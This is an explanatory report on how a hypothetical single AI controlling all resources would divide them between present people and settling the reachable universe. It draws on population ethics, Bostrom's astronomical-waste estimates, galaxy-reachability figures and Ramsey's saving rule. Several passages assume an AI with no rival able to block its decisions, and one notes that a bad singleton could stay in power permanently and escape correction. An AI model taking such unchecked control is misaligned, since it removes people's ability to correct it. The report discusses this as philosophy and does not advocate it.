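# Present people or cosmic expansion: how an AI that controls all resources should divide them

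## The decision, and the ideas needed to discuss it

Economists planning for climate change or public debt ask how much people alive today should give up for those who might live later, and philosophers ask the same about the far future. Very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could raise this question in an extreme form. Suppose a single AI system controls every resource within humanity's reach. It could use those resources to help present people, meaning everyone alive when the decision is made, above all by ending disease and ageing so that they live far longer and better than anyone does now. Or it could use them to settle the reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that a probe leaving now could ever reach despite the expansion of space, and fill it with valuable lives. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, estimate that a billion billion or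 more stars are within reach, which is over a hundred million for each person alive.

Nobody has had to make this decision, and the literature discusses it through imagined cases. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) imagine a genie that grants exactly one wish. It can do anything the laws of physics permit, such as sending craft to the planets of other stars, or taking planets apart and rebuilding them as swarms of machinery around a sun. It cannot do moral reasoning of its own, so people may tell it to follow a definite moral theory but not to do whatever is good. Whoever makes the wish must therefore already have a view about what the cosmos should be used for.

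*The astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, replaces the genie with a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human cognitive ability. This AI faithfully pursues the objective people give it, which is to use the energy of the accessible universe to create as much human value as possible. Usable energy dissipates all the time, so starting early is very valuable. But the AI begins with only the resources near at hand, and some of those keep people on Earth alive. Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, would not remove the difficulty, because the AI already does what its makers intend and the dispute is about what they should intend.

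### A single decision-maker

In this report, a controlling AI is a single AI system with no rival able to block its decisions about resources. It is one kind of singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. By his definition, that agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

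A singleton could be a machine, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone finds it in their interest to follow and enforce. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization lay within reach. A singleton could let many agents pursue their own goals, as a liberal state does, and a superintelligent one might enforce a few background conditions so unobtrusively that its inhabitants hardly noticed it.

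If several powers were in control, competition between them would determine the split between present people and space. Each would have a reason to send probes early, because the others might claim the stars first. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which such a race uses up the resources they are competing for. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that developers racing to build superintelligence may invest less in safety research and resist delays for installing and testing controls.

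A controlling AI does not face these pressures. Waiting still loses energy as stars burn, but the AI can wait a century without losing a galaxy to a competitor, and it can set aside a region for people who could never have defended it. The AI's goals then determine the split, rather than markets or war.

The same freedom makes a bad goal hard to correct. If one state among many ruins itself, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may overtake it, and reformers may copy what works elsewhere. Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would have none of these checks, and that surveillance and other security technology might keep it stable forever. He suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies inside itself to reduce this risk. If a controlling AI starts out with a goal that gives present people nothing, nobody can bargain on their behalf.

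### Four ways in which the aims compete

The simplest way that helping present people can compete with cosmic expansion is by delaying it. For example, the AI might devote its first ten years of industrial output to medicine for everyone on Earth and launch its probes ten years later than it could have.

Accepted risk differs in that present people may gain from haste. It involves existential risk, which is a risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of the value the future could hold. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that superintelligence could raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If the AI immediately deploys an untested technology that might extend lives this much, fewer people die waiting for it, but a failure could kill everyone and prevent any settlement of space.

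The aims also compete over how much to consume and how much to save. The AI could let people use up a stock of energy this century, or invest it in industry that would later support a larger settlement. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most of the potential of the reachable universe could be realized only over very long times, but that this delay matters little to "patient" actors. People who expect drastic life extension may become patient themselves, they add, since they might live long enough to benefit from what was saved.

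The AI also has to divide matter and territory. It could leave the planets of the Solar System to humans and other life from Earth, or dismantle the planets to build computers that run happier minds.

The decision depends partly on whether the AI can divide what is at stake. It can give the Earth to one use and a distant galaxy to another, but it cannot split a chance of extinction, since one catastrophe would destroy both present people and the cosmic settlement. A generous allotment to present people can therefore take little from cosmic expansion when the conflict is over territory, and a great deal when it is over safety.

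### Whose welfare counts

Two AIs with the same factual beliefs could still divide resources differently if only one had the goal of creating happy people. Whether a new happy life makes the world better is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people are born and who they are.

On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, so adding happy people is good. Greaves calls this Totalism in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field. The introductory article *Population Ethics* expresses the value of an outcome as N × Q, the number of people multiplied by their average quality of life. A hundred people at level 10 are therefore as good as two hundred at level 5, since both outcomes total 1,000 units. The sum needs a zero point, and Greaves reports that philosophers generally place it where life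 becomes worth living. Lives below that point subtract from the total.

On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter only for how they affect people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, so failing to create happy people is no loss. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

Suppose an AI has ten present people in its care and two plans to choose from. The figures are invented and measure each person's lifetime welfare.

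| Plan | Present people | People who exist only under this plan | Sum for everyone | Sum for present people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lives | 10 at 100 | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Settlement | 10 at 60 | 1,000 at 50 | 50,600 | 600 |

On the total view, Settlement is much better. On the person-affecting view, Long lives is better, because each of the ten would lose 40 units under Settlement and nobody misses out if the AI never creates the thousand settlers.

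The word "anyway" matters because if the thousand were going to exist under both plans, their welfare would count on either view. But very few future people meet that condition. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, points out that an action with a significant effect on the future very probably also changes which people are born, for example because different sperm fertilize different eggs. On the person-affecting view, then, the only people whose welfare counts in practice are present people and children already conceived. The more recent paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, simply defines the person-affecting perspective as a focus on the interests of existing people, and contrasts it with an "impersonal" perspective that includes all possible future generations. The total view is one of several impersonal views; another ranks outcomes by average welfare, regardless of how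 many people exist.

Narveson's line is about happy people and leaves open what to say about miserable ones. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* describes a button that would create a man called Zeke, who would have sixty years of suffering and no happiness, without helping or harming anyone else. Pummer takes it as clear that pressing the button would be wrong. His version of the person-affecting view implies this, because there is something to be said against creating Zeke from Zeke's own standpoint. If the button would instead create a happy Zeke, there would be no requirement to press it. Philosophers call this difference the procreation asymmetry, or just the asymmetry.

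Pummer states the asymmetry in terms of what morality requires. McMahan, in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, states it in terms of reasons. McMahan says there is a moral reason not to cause a person to exist if their life would be miserable, but no reason to cause a person to exist because their life would be worth living. This claim about happy lives is stronger than Pummer's, because one can have a reason to do something without being required to do it. Under the asymmetry, any miserable settlers would count against settling space, while the happiness of the rest would give no reason in favour of it. On the total view, the AI would add the happiness and the misery together.

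### How the amounts add up

The number of possible settlers matters to the decision only if their welfare adds up. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* calls an evaluation aggregative when it does not count one person's welfare for less just because many other happy people exist. The trillionth happy settler then adds as much value as the first. Someone who values diversity might disagree, since each further life may add less that is new. A person-affecting utilitarian adds up welfare just as the total view does, but over far fewer people, as in the last column of the table.

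Diminishing returns means that each further unit of a resource, or of lifespan, adds less value for a person than the one before. Bostrom's example is Bill Gates, whose well-being does not seem dramatically higher than that of many people with far less money. If the pattern holds for a controlling AI's resources, the AI could give present people nearly all the welfare they can get from resources and have almost everything left over. A thousandth planet adds very little for someone who already has the use of 999, but as a home for a new population it could add as much, on the total view, as the first planet did.

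This pattern may not hold with advanced technology, which might convert resources into welfare in ways that no billionaire can buy today, such as greatly expanded mental powers or an indefinitely long subjective life. Bostrom thinks it is not at all clear that the value of these must fall off sharply above some level. If it doesn't, present people could make good use of whole galaxies, and their welfare would compete with cosmic expansion for resources.

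An AI might also count welfare for less merely because it comes later. The yearly rate at which it does so is called a pure time discount rate. This rate does not include the risk of dying before a postponed benefit arrives, which Bostrom models separately. At 3 percent a year, one of the rates he uses, welfare a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as welfare today, and welfare a thousand years from now for less than a trillionth, so distant galaxies would hardly affect the decision.

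But discounting also reduces the value of very long lives. If one person is certain to live 40 more years and another 1,400 more, then without discounting the longer stretch is worth 35 times the shorter. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 40 years are worth about as much as 23 undiscounted years, and the 1,400 about as much as 33. An AI that used this rate would care little about settling space, and not very much about lifespans of a thousand years or more either.

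### Where the aims coincide

For much of the way, the AI would not have to choose between present people and cosmic expansion. Bostrom and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up research, allowing both outward growth, through self-replicating spacecraft, and inward growth, through better health, longer life and richer experience. They therefore want life originating on Earth to *eventually* reach its full potential, and progress to come *soon enough* for people alive now to enjoy some of it. The weight given to each wish depends on the values of whoever is choosing. Early progress toward superintelligence serves both, as long as speed does not reduce safety.

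Safety also serves both present people and cosmic expansion. *Astronomical Waste* estimates that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each person alive. If medicine can defeat ageing, they would also lose the chance of a vastly longer life. Extinction would also end any prospect of settling space. So a total utilitarian and a person-affecting utilitarian both want to prevent it, and they disagree only when more safety takes more time, because present people die during the delay. Both also have some interest in settlement, since present people who lived long enough could use the resources of distant stars themselves.

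Present people and cosmic expansion probably compete most for matter at the start, when everything the AI can use is close to Earth and people need some of it to stay alive. Once a probe has reached another star and begun building from material there, further growth in that system need not take anything from people at home.

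## What a year's delay in settling space costs

Suppose an AI that controls all resources delays launching its probes for a year so that its first factories can make medicine for people on Earth. During that year the stars keep burning and nobody uses their light. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates how many lives that light could have supported and counts them as the loss from the delay.

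### Counting the lives

The calculation covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Bostrom takes it to hold about 10¹³ stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros, or ten trillion). He supposes that a planet-sized computer running on the energy of one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. All the stars together could then support

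10¹³ × 10⁴² = 10⁵⁵ operations a second,

and dividing by the needs of one brain gives 10³⁸ simulated people living at the same time. If each of them lives for a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century lasts about three billion seconds, so each second costs roughly 10²⁹.

Bostrom repeats the calculation for people with ordinary bodies. He supposes that ten billion of them could live around an average star, or 10²³ in the whole supercluster. Each second of delay then prevents over 10¹³ lives. A full year prevents about 10²¹ biological lives, or 10³⁶ simulated ones. The loss is permanent only because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. If the fuel could be saved, the same number of people would live, but later.

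Some of these inputs are much less certain than others. The first figure roughly approximates something real, since astronomers can observe stars. The estimate of a star's computing power comes from a manuscript by Robert Bradbury and presupposes molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, which nobody has made on anything like this scale. The simulated version also needs a philosophical assumption, made explicit in an Effective Altruism Forum entry on Bostrom's argument, that consciousness and whatever else matters morally about a brain depend only on how the brain functions and could therefore exist in a computer. If that is false, the 10³⁸ simulated people would have no welfare.

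The biological version avoids this assumption, but its figure of ten billion people per star is a supposition. Both versions assume that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom thinks this is a modest assumption, because a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions.

He also cites a far higher figure, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which Milan Ćirković derived from the rate at which entropy increases. Bostrom prefers not to rely on it because it assumes that technology could put all the lost entropy to productive use. The highest of the three estimates is 10²³ times the lowest, but Bostrom thinks the exact figure doesn't matter as long as it is huge.

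### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed, because an AI that hurries may never settle anything. He holds this view even though settling space one second sooner would add more lives than any charity could hope to save. He claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect lasts years or decades.

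The claim is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a settled supercluster would support *V* lives a year for *T* years, and that settlement has a probability *p* of happening. The expected number of lives is *p* × *V* × *T*. Now suppose the AI waits *d* years and in return raises the probability by one percentage point. The expected number becomes (*p* + 0.01) × *V* × (*T* − *d*). The two are equal when

*d* = 0.01 × *T* / (*p* + 0.01).

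If *T* is a billion years and the extra precaution would make settlement certain, *d* is 10 million years. If settlement had only an even chance without the precaution, the AI could wait nearly 20 million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so "over 10 million" is a low estimate.

The result does not depend on *V*, so this choice is the same whether a star supports ten billion people or a vast number of simulated ones. Somebody who rejects Bradbury's computers entirely can still accept Bostrom's conclusion. The calculation assumes the total view and gives later lives full weight, though Bostrom thinks the result could hold even with some discounting.

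Waiting must also be safe, a condition Bostrom does not discuss. If civilization faces an existential risk of 0.1 percent a decade while it stays on one planet, about a century of delay cancels the percentage point that the AI gained by waiting. A controlling AI that had already removed most dangers could wait far longer, but 10 million years is the right figure only if the risk of waiting is close to zero.

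### How much slips out of reach

Waiting also puts some galaxies permanently out of the AI's reach. The expansion of space between groups of galaxies is accelerating, so even light that leaves now will never reach the most distant ones. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today can reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. No probe can outrun light, so the AI cannot reach anything farther away. The sphere within that distance contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, and is less than 5 percent of what astronomers can currently see.

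The sphere's radius shrinks by about one light year each year, measured against the present positions of the galaxies. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the share of volume lost each year is three times the share of radius lost, or about one part in 5 billion (3 divided by 16.5 billion). About three galaxies pass out of reach each year, which Ord puts at thousands of stars every second. He gives the following losses for longer delays.

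| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

After roughly 150 billion years nothing would remain within reach except the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, counting our own, that gravity holds together.

On Bostrom's biological estimate, a year's delay means at least 10²¹ fewer lives in one supercluster. That is less than a billionth of what the AI could ever achieve, because the total is so large. The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar fraction with a cruder argument, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Bostrom's argument. He reasoned that the universe has existed for something like 10 billion years, so its resources are unlikely to decay by much more than one part in 10 billion a year. At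 that rate, waiting a decade loses about a billionth of the attainable value, while a 0.1 percent existential risk loses a million times as much.

Wasted starlight may be an even smaller fraction. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light. Matter that spirals into a black hole releases 5.7 percent, so a civilization that could exploit this might get far more energy from a dead star than it lost while the star was shining. It might also do better to store the energy for later, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures. In 500 billion years the background temperature of space will be about a trillionth of what it is now, which in principle allows a trillion times as much computation from the same fuel. Other physicists dispute whether this strategy is useful, and Ord treats the figure as an upper bound, since hardware may never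 work at such temperatures. But if something like it is possible, the AI would have reason to secure distant matter soon, though it would not need to hurry to use it.

### Speed and material

Probes slower than light reach far fewer galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate how many are reachable at three launch speeds and what kind of rocket could stop a probe at its destination. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from local material and build whatever else the settlement needs. The last column assumes that collectors around the Sun capture its whole output and convert a third into usable energy.

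| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Greatest distance, in light years | Bright galaxies in reach | Rocket and launch mass of one probe | Time to power every launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion | 116 million | fission, 35 tonnes | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 762 million | fusion, 15 tonnes | 6 hours |
| 99% | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | antimatter, 5 kg | 2.3 hours |

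Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, so their 4.13 billion cannot be compared directly with Ord's 20 billion. Their probes also coast, and the expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. Ord considers craft that stop and accelerate again along the way. A craft that maintained half the speed of light would get half as far as light and reach an eighth as many galaxies. It would get about twice as far as the coasting probe in the table. The share that the AI loses by waiting is nearly the same at any speed of at least 2 percent of light speed.

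The AI should therefore care much more about how fast its probes travel than about when they leave. Probes travelling at 99 percent of light speed can reach more than five times as many galaxies as probes travelling at 80 percent. If the AI needed a thousand years of research to achieve the higher speed, about one galaxy in 5 million would move out of reach during the wait.

The launches need very little material. The fusion fleet, the heaviest of the three, sends two probes to each of 762 million galaxies and has less than a ten-billionth of Mercury's mass. The collectors need far more, and Armstrong and Sandberg propose building them from Mercury. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use the power to mine and launch material for more collectors, which would supply more power for the next round. If each round of processing takes five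 years, they would use up the planet in just over 31 years, most of it in the last four. Mercury makes up less than 0.1 percent of the mass of the Solar System's planets.

If the design works, the AI in the opening example hardly needs to choose. It could send a small mining operation to Mercury while factories on Earth kept making medicine, and neither project would delay the other much. Collectors that caught all the Sun's light would darken the Earth, but by Ord's figures the Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so the AI could let that light through and lose almost no energy.

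The probe design may not work, and Armstrong and Sandberg name intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as their weakest assumptions. At 99 percent of light speed, a dust grain of about a trillionth of a kilogram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade, so they allow for 40 probes per galaxy so that one can be expected to survive. The number needed rises exponentially with the density of the dust. For the most distant galaxies, ten times as much dust would raise it from about 30 to several hundred trillion, and they concede that travel beyond the Local Group would then become problematic. A heavier payload matters less. With a 500-tonne machine, their upper limit, powering the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years, still a negligible delay by Ord's table.

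### The number or the fraction

Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that the yearly loss of galaxies gives humanity no reason to rush, because "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters". This is right when the AI compares delay with existential risk, because both losses are then shares of the same total. Losing a billionth of it to delay is better than losing a thousandth to risk, however large the total is.

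Present people's welfare is not a share of that total, however, so on the total view the AI has to compare absolute amounts. Suppose a delay would let the AI extend the remaining life of each of eight billion people from 40 years to 1,400, the figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That would add about 10¹³ years of life. On Bostrom's biological estimate, 10²³ people could be living in the supercluster, and together they would live 10¹³ years in about three thousandths of a second. If the AI delayed settlement by one second to help present people, it would lose almost three hundred times as much life as it gained.

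So on the total view, the small fraction does not protect present people. They would need an AI that valued the future differently, such as one that values each further life less as the population grows. That AI might consider a future with a billionth fewer people practically as good as the full one. But if it counted present people as part of the same vast population, their extra years would add almost no value either. It would have to count them separately to give them real weight. Bostrom adds that the argument against waste holds as long as some significant part of what is good keeps adding up without limit.

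### If other civilizations get there first

Bostrom's estimate assumes that the supercluster is empty. He acknowledges in a footnote that the larger the region considered, the less certain it is that nobody else will settle parts of it first. A 2007 Bayesian Investor blog post about his paper says that his conclusion would be invalid if most of the universe were very probably occupied already, but its author knows of no plausible argument for a probability that high.

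Nobody has seen an alien probe, although Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from over two and a half million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. This is weaker evidence against other expanding civilizations than it seems, because Armstrong and Sandberg also think a civilization could settle the Milky Way discreetly without much extra trouble. Ord points out that if a distant civilization expands at close to the speed of light, the first light from its expansion reaches us only shortly before its probes do, so we would not see it coming until then.

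Neighbours like that would increase the loss from waiting. Suppose rivals two billion light years away on all sides expanded as fast as the AI's probes and started at about the same time. Ignoring the expansion of space, the borders would form halfway, a billion light years out. Each year of delay would move them half a light year closer, and the AI would lose about 1.5 billionths of its territory, some eight times Ord's fraction. That is still tiny compared with a 0.1 percent risk of extinction, so Bostrom's preference for safety still holds.

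Wiblin (2026), on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, raises the possibility that humanity's actions over the next few centuries could permanently decide Earth's share of the cosmos. With neighbours at this distance, a delay of three centuries would move the borders by only 150 light years. Those centuries could therefore be decisive only for reasons other than lost time, such as whether humanity survives them or ever sends probes.

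For a total utilitarian, the welfare of others who settle the territory counts too, so the AI should count as a loss only the difference between the lives they create and those it would have created. That loss may be close to zero if the neighbours fill their galaxies with happy beings. If they leave the galaxies empty or fill them with misery, it could be larger than anything in Bostrom's calculation, which leaves out lives that are worse than nothing.

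### If settlement is impossible

Armstrong and Sandberg consider whether technology might be more limited than they assume. Perhaps no machine can keep working for the millions of years it takes to travel between galaxies, or nobody can get a large object up to the necessary speed. They see no theoretical reason to expect such limits, but nobody has tested this.

If probes could cross between stars but not between galaxy groups, the AI would lose no galaxies by waiting, because gravity holds the Local Group together as space expands. It would lose only the energy that stars burn in the meantime, and the smallest stars burn for trillions of years. The fraction also depends on cosmology. Ord assumes the standard model, in which the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. If expansion did not accelerate, there would be no fixed limit on how many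 galaxies a probe could reach, and a year's delay would put none of them permanently out of reach. If dark energy grew stronger, expansion might eventually tear even atoms apart, and each year would be a larger share of the time remaining.

If nobody can ever leave the Solar System, delay loses no settlement, and the AI can give its full attention to life within it. Safety still matters a great deal. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) estimates that humanity has over 200,000 more years if it lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, and perhaps a billion before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. With a population of ten billion and lifespans of a century, 10¹⁷ people would live over that billion years, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would still save 10¹⁵ lives in expectation.

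An AI deciding when to launch would not know which of these cases it was in. If it thought settlement had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the expected loss on Bostrom's biological estimate would fall from 10¹³ lives per second of delay to 10¹⁰, which is still more than the number of people alive today.

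## How much a planner should save for the far future

Once its probes have left, a controlling AI still has to decide each year how much of its output people may consume and how much should go into further growth. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked what share of its income a nation should save to get the greatest sum of enjoyment over all time. He imagined a community that lasts forever, never changes in size, and makes no discoveries except those that growing wealth brings. He also assumed that no later generation would selfishly spend the savings of earlier ones, and that no war or earthquake would destroy those savings.

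Ramsey's problem fits a controlling AI better than it fits any nation in one respect, which is that the AI might be able to guarantee that a savings plan will be kept. It could still be in charge ten thousand years later, whereas a government cannot guarantee that its successors will follow its plan.

### The saving formula

Suppose each unit of capital, meaning anything the AI can use to produce more, yields *r* units of output a year, regardless of how much capital already exists. Any output that people do not consume becomes new capital.

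The number η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more unit if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2. So when consumption grows at rate *g*, the value of one more unit falls at rate η × *g*. The AI may also apply a pure time discount rate, δ (delta).

Now let the AI withhold one unit of consumption this year and release it next year. The unit grows by *r* while its value falls by δ + η × *g*. If the growth is larger than the fall, the AI should withhold more, and if it is smaller, less. On the best plan the two are equal:

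*r* = δ + η × *g*, so *g* = (*r* − δ)/η.

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. It determines how fast consumption should grow but not where it should start. For that, capital has to grow at the same rate as consumption. If capital grew more slowly, people would eventually eat it up, and if it grew faster, the AI would be accumulating capital that nobody ever got to enjoy. An AI that saves a share *s* of its income makes its capital grow at *s* × *r*, and this equals *g* when

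*s* = (1 − δ/*r*)/η.

Without discounting, the formula reduces to 1/η, so the AI should save 67 percent of its income if η is 1.5 and 50 percent if η is 2, whatever the return. A higher return makes each saved unit produce more, but it also makes later people richer, so each extra unit benefits them less, and the two effects cancel.

Ramsey also gives a shorter argument, which he credits to the economist John Maynard Keynes. Suppose there is a highest attainable rate of enjoyment, which Ramsey calls Bliss, and a community saves £300 a year to reach it. If the community saves one pound less, it reaches Bliss a three-hundredth of a year later, and so loses a three-hundredth of the difference between a year's enjoyment at Bliss and a year's enjoyment now. It is saving the right amount when spending that pound would add exactly as much enjoyment as the delay would lose. Using illustrative figures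 for how enjoyment rises with income, Ramsey found that a family on £500 a year should save about £300, and he remarked that hardly anyone would normally suggest so much.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) applies the formula, with a return of 5 percent, to values that the economists William Cline, William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern chose in their work on climate change. The table adds η = 2. Its last column shows how long it takes for consumption to reach the level people could have had at the start by saving nothing.

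| Values | η | δ per year | Share saved | Growth of consumption per year | Years to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 1.5 | 0 | 67% | 3.3% | 33 |
| No discounting, higher η | 2 | 0 | 50% | 2.5% | 28 |
| Nordhaus | 1 | 3% | 40% | 2.0% | 26 |
| Stern | 1 | 0.1% | 98% | 4.9% | 80 |

China has saved 40 to 45 percent of its income in recent years, but no country has come near 98 percent. Under the formula, a community must save the same share however poor it is.

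An AI's industry might grow much faster than 5 percent a year. If factories that copy themselves returned 100 percent a year and η were 1.5, the AI should save 65 percent with a discount rate δ of 3 percent and 67 percent with δ at zero, so the dispute over δ would hardly matter. People would recover their starting income in under two years. Such growth would soon exhaust nearby material, since self-copying machines could use up Mercury within decades. After that, the return depends on how fast the AI can reach new matter.

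### When no plan is best

If η is 1 and the AI doesn't discount, the formula gives a saving rate of 100 percent, so nobody ever consumes anything. This is the worst possible plan, but every other plan is worse than one that saves more. At a return of 5 percent, a plan that saves 95 percent starts with half the consumption of one that saves 90 percent, but its consumption grows faster, catches up after about 277 years and stays higher forever. A plan that saves 99 percent overtakes the 95 percent plan after about 800 years.

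When η is 1 or below, welfare rises without limit as consumption grows, so later people's gains eventually outweigh any sacrifice short of giving up everything. When η is above 1, welfare has an upper limit. People already close to that limit gain little from more saving, so a best plan can exist.

A stock that does not grow raises a similar problem, which the mathematician David Gale illustrated with a cake. Diminishing returns favour equal slices, but if the cake has to feed people for ever, the size of each equal slice is zero. An AI that lived off a fixed store of energy indefinitely would face the same problem.

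If the end date is known, a best plan exists again, but it allows little consumption at first. With η at 1 and no discounting, the AI should divide its capital into equal portions, one for each remaining year, and let each portion grow until its year comes. At a return of 5 percent, people in the first year may consume 2 percent of income if the end is a thousand years away, and 0.002 percent if it is a million years away. The second figure is far too severe, because no economy could grow at 5 percent for a million years, but a longer horizon always lowers the first year's share.

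### Richer people or more people

In Ramsey's model, diminishing returns limit how much people alive now should give up for the future, because the population stays constant. All growth therefore makes each person richer, so people alive now are poorer than anyone who will live later, and an extra unit of consumption does the most good when it goes to them.

An AI settling space could use its savings to add people at the same standard of living instead. Consumption per head would then not grow, so *g* would be zero and would no longer provide the protection that positive growth does. For example, suppose a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their consumption, so that life becomes worth living at one unit. Ten present people consume 10 units each, and the AI has 10 more to give. Sharing these among the ten would raise total welfare by about 0.95, while using them to create an eleventh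 person who also consumes 10 units would raise it by about 2.3. On the total view, the AI should therefore create the new person.

When a planner uses savings to create new people, doubling the resources doubles total welfare, as if η were zero. An AI that holds the total view and does not discount future welfare would put nearly everything into growth for as long as growth increased total welfare, and would create most of its people late. Ramsey noted that a probable increase in population is a reason to save even more. On the person-affecting view, the settlers give the AI no reason to save, so it should save only what present people will later want to consume.

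Greaves explains in *Discounting for climate change* that the standard measure of value in economists' models multiplies the discount factor, the number of people and each person's welfare at each date. This is harmless when every option has the same population, but using it to compare different populations amounts to accepting the total view. A designer who copied the formula into an AI would therefore settle a question in population ethics, perhaps without noticing.

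### What discounting does to expansion

By *t* years after launch, the AI can have settled at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light years, whose volume grows with the cube of *t*. If value is proportional to settled volume, the discounted value of year *t* is therefore proportional to

*t*³ × e^(−δ*t*).

The volume grows as the cube of time, so its growth rate is 3/*t* a year, which keeps falling, while the discount rate δ stays constant. Each year therefore counts for more than the one before until *t* = 3/δ, and for less after that. With a discount rate of 1 percent, the peak comes after 300 years, and with 0.001 percent, after 300,000.

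If an AI discounts the future at a constant annual rate δ, about 99 percent of the discounted value comes before year 10/δ, which is a thousand years at 1 percent and a million at 0.001 percent. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so even an AI with the lower rate would care very little about any large galaxy except our own. At any constant positive rate, the far future eventually stops dominating the total. To give much weight to galaxies billions of light years away, an AI would need a rate of around a billionth a year or less.

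Discounting changes the choice between speed and safety just as much. Without it, Bostrom estimates that a percentage point of safety is worth over 10 million years of delay. If the AI discounts at an annual rate δ, a delay of *d* years multiplies the value of the whole settlement by e^(−δ*d*). If settlement is already likely, a percentage point of safety is then worth about one year of delay at a rate of 1 percent, and about a thousand years at 0.001 percent. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds only at extremely low discount rates.

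Discounting favours present people much less when the competing settlers would live around nearby stars. Suppose there are four stars in every thousand cubic light years, roughly the density around the Sun, and each supports ten billion people (Bostrom's figure) as soon as light leaving Earth now could reach it. At 3 percent a year, the discounted total of settlers' life-years is still about 4,600 times that of eight billion present people who live for ever. If the settlers need 300 years to fill each system, the ratio falls to about 0.6. An AI that discounts at ordinary rates might therefore favour either side, depending on how quickly new settlements grow.

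### The case for counting all times equally

Ramsey considered discounting later enjoyment "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of the imagination. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already written that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". The one exception he allowed was that effects on later people, and even their existence, are less certain. Derek Parfit thought people often confuse this uncertainty with time itself. He argues in *An attack on the social discount rate* that a prediction about the distant future is less likely to be right, but that this gives no reason to care less about the effect if the prediction is right.

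A constant discount rate also has absurd results over long periods. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen illustrated this with a person who dies of cancer at 25 because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert. At 1 percent a year, one death outweighs 400 million deaths two thousand years later.

All of this applies to an AI at least as strongly as to a government. Ramsey took a different tone in a 1925 talk to friends than in his paper, saying that the world will cool and everything will die, but that the present value of this "at compound interest is almost nothing". In *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, Dasgupta (2023) finds the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation convincing: Ramsey was expressing his personal discount rate in the talk, and the rate suitable for public decisions in the paper. An AI that plans for everyone has no lifetime of its own on which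 to base a personal rate.

The AI might be told to adopt other people's discount rate. *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (Gottlieb, 2022) describes a telephone survey in which respondents would give up 45 lives a century from now to save one today, and another study with ratios of up to 243 to one. If the discount rate is constant, these ratios imply about 3.8 and 5.5 percent a year. Gottlieb considers such preferences deeply immoral, though he thinks they explain why voters are unlikely to pay for large space colonies. An AI that followed them would have little reason to expand beyond the nearest stars.

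Sidgwick's exception justifies something that works like a discount rate. If humanity has a constant chance of dying out each year, the probability that anyone will be alive to enjoy a given year's welfare falls at a constant rate the further ahead that year is. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, defend discounting for this reason alone. They imagine an impartial judge who has an equal chance of being each person, provided that person's generation comes into existence. Stern's 0.1 percent a year in the table is meant to represent the risk of extinction.

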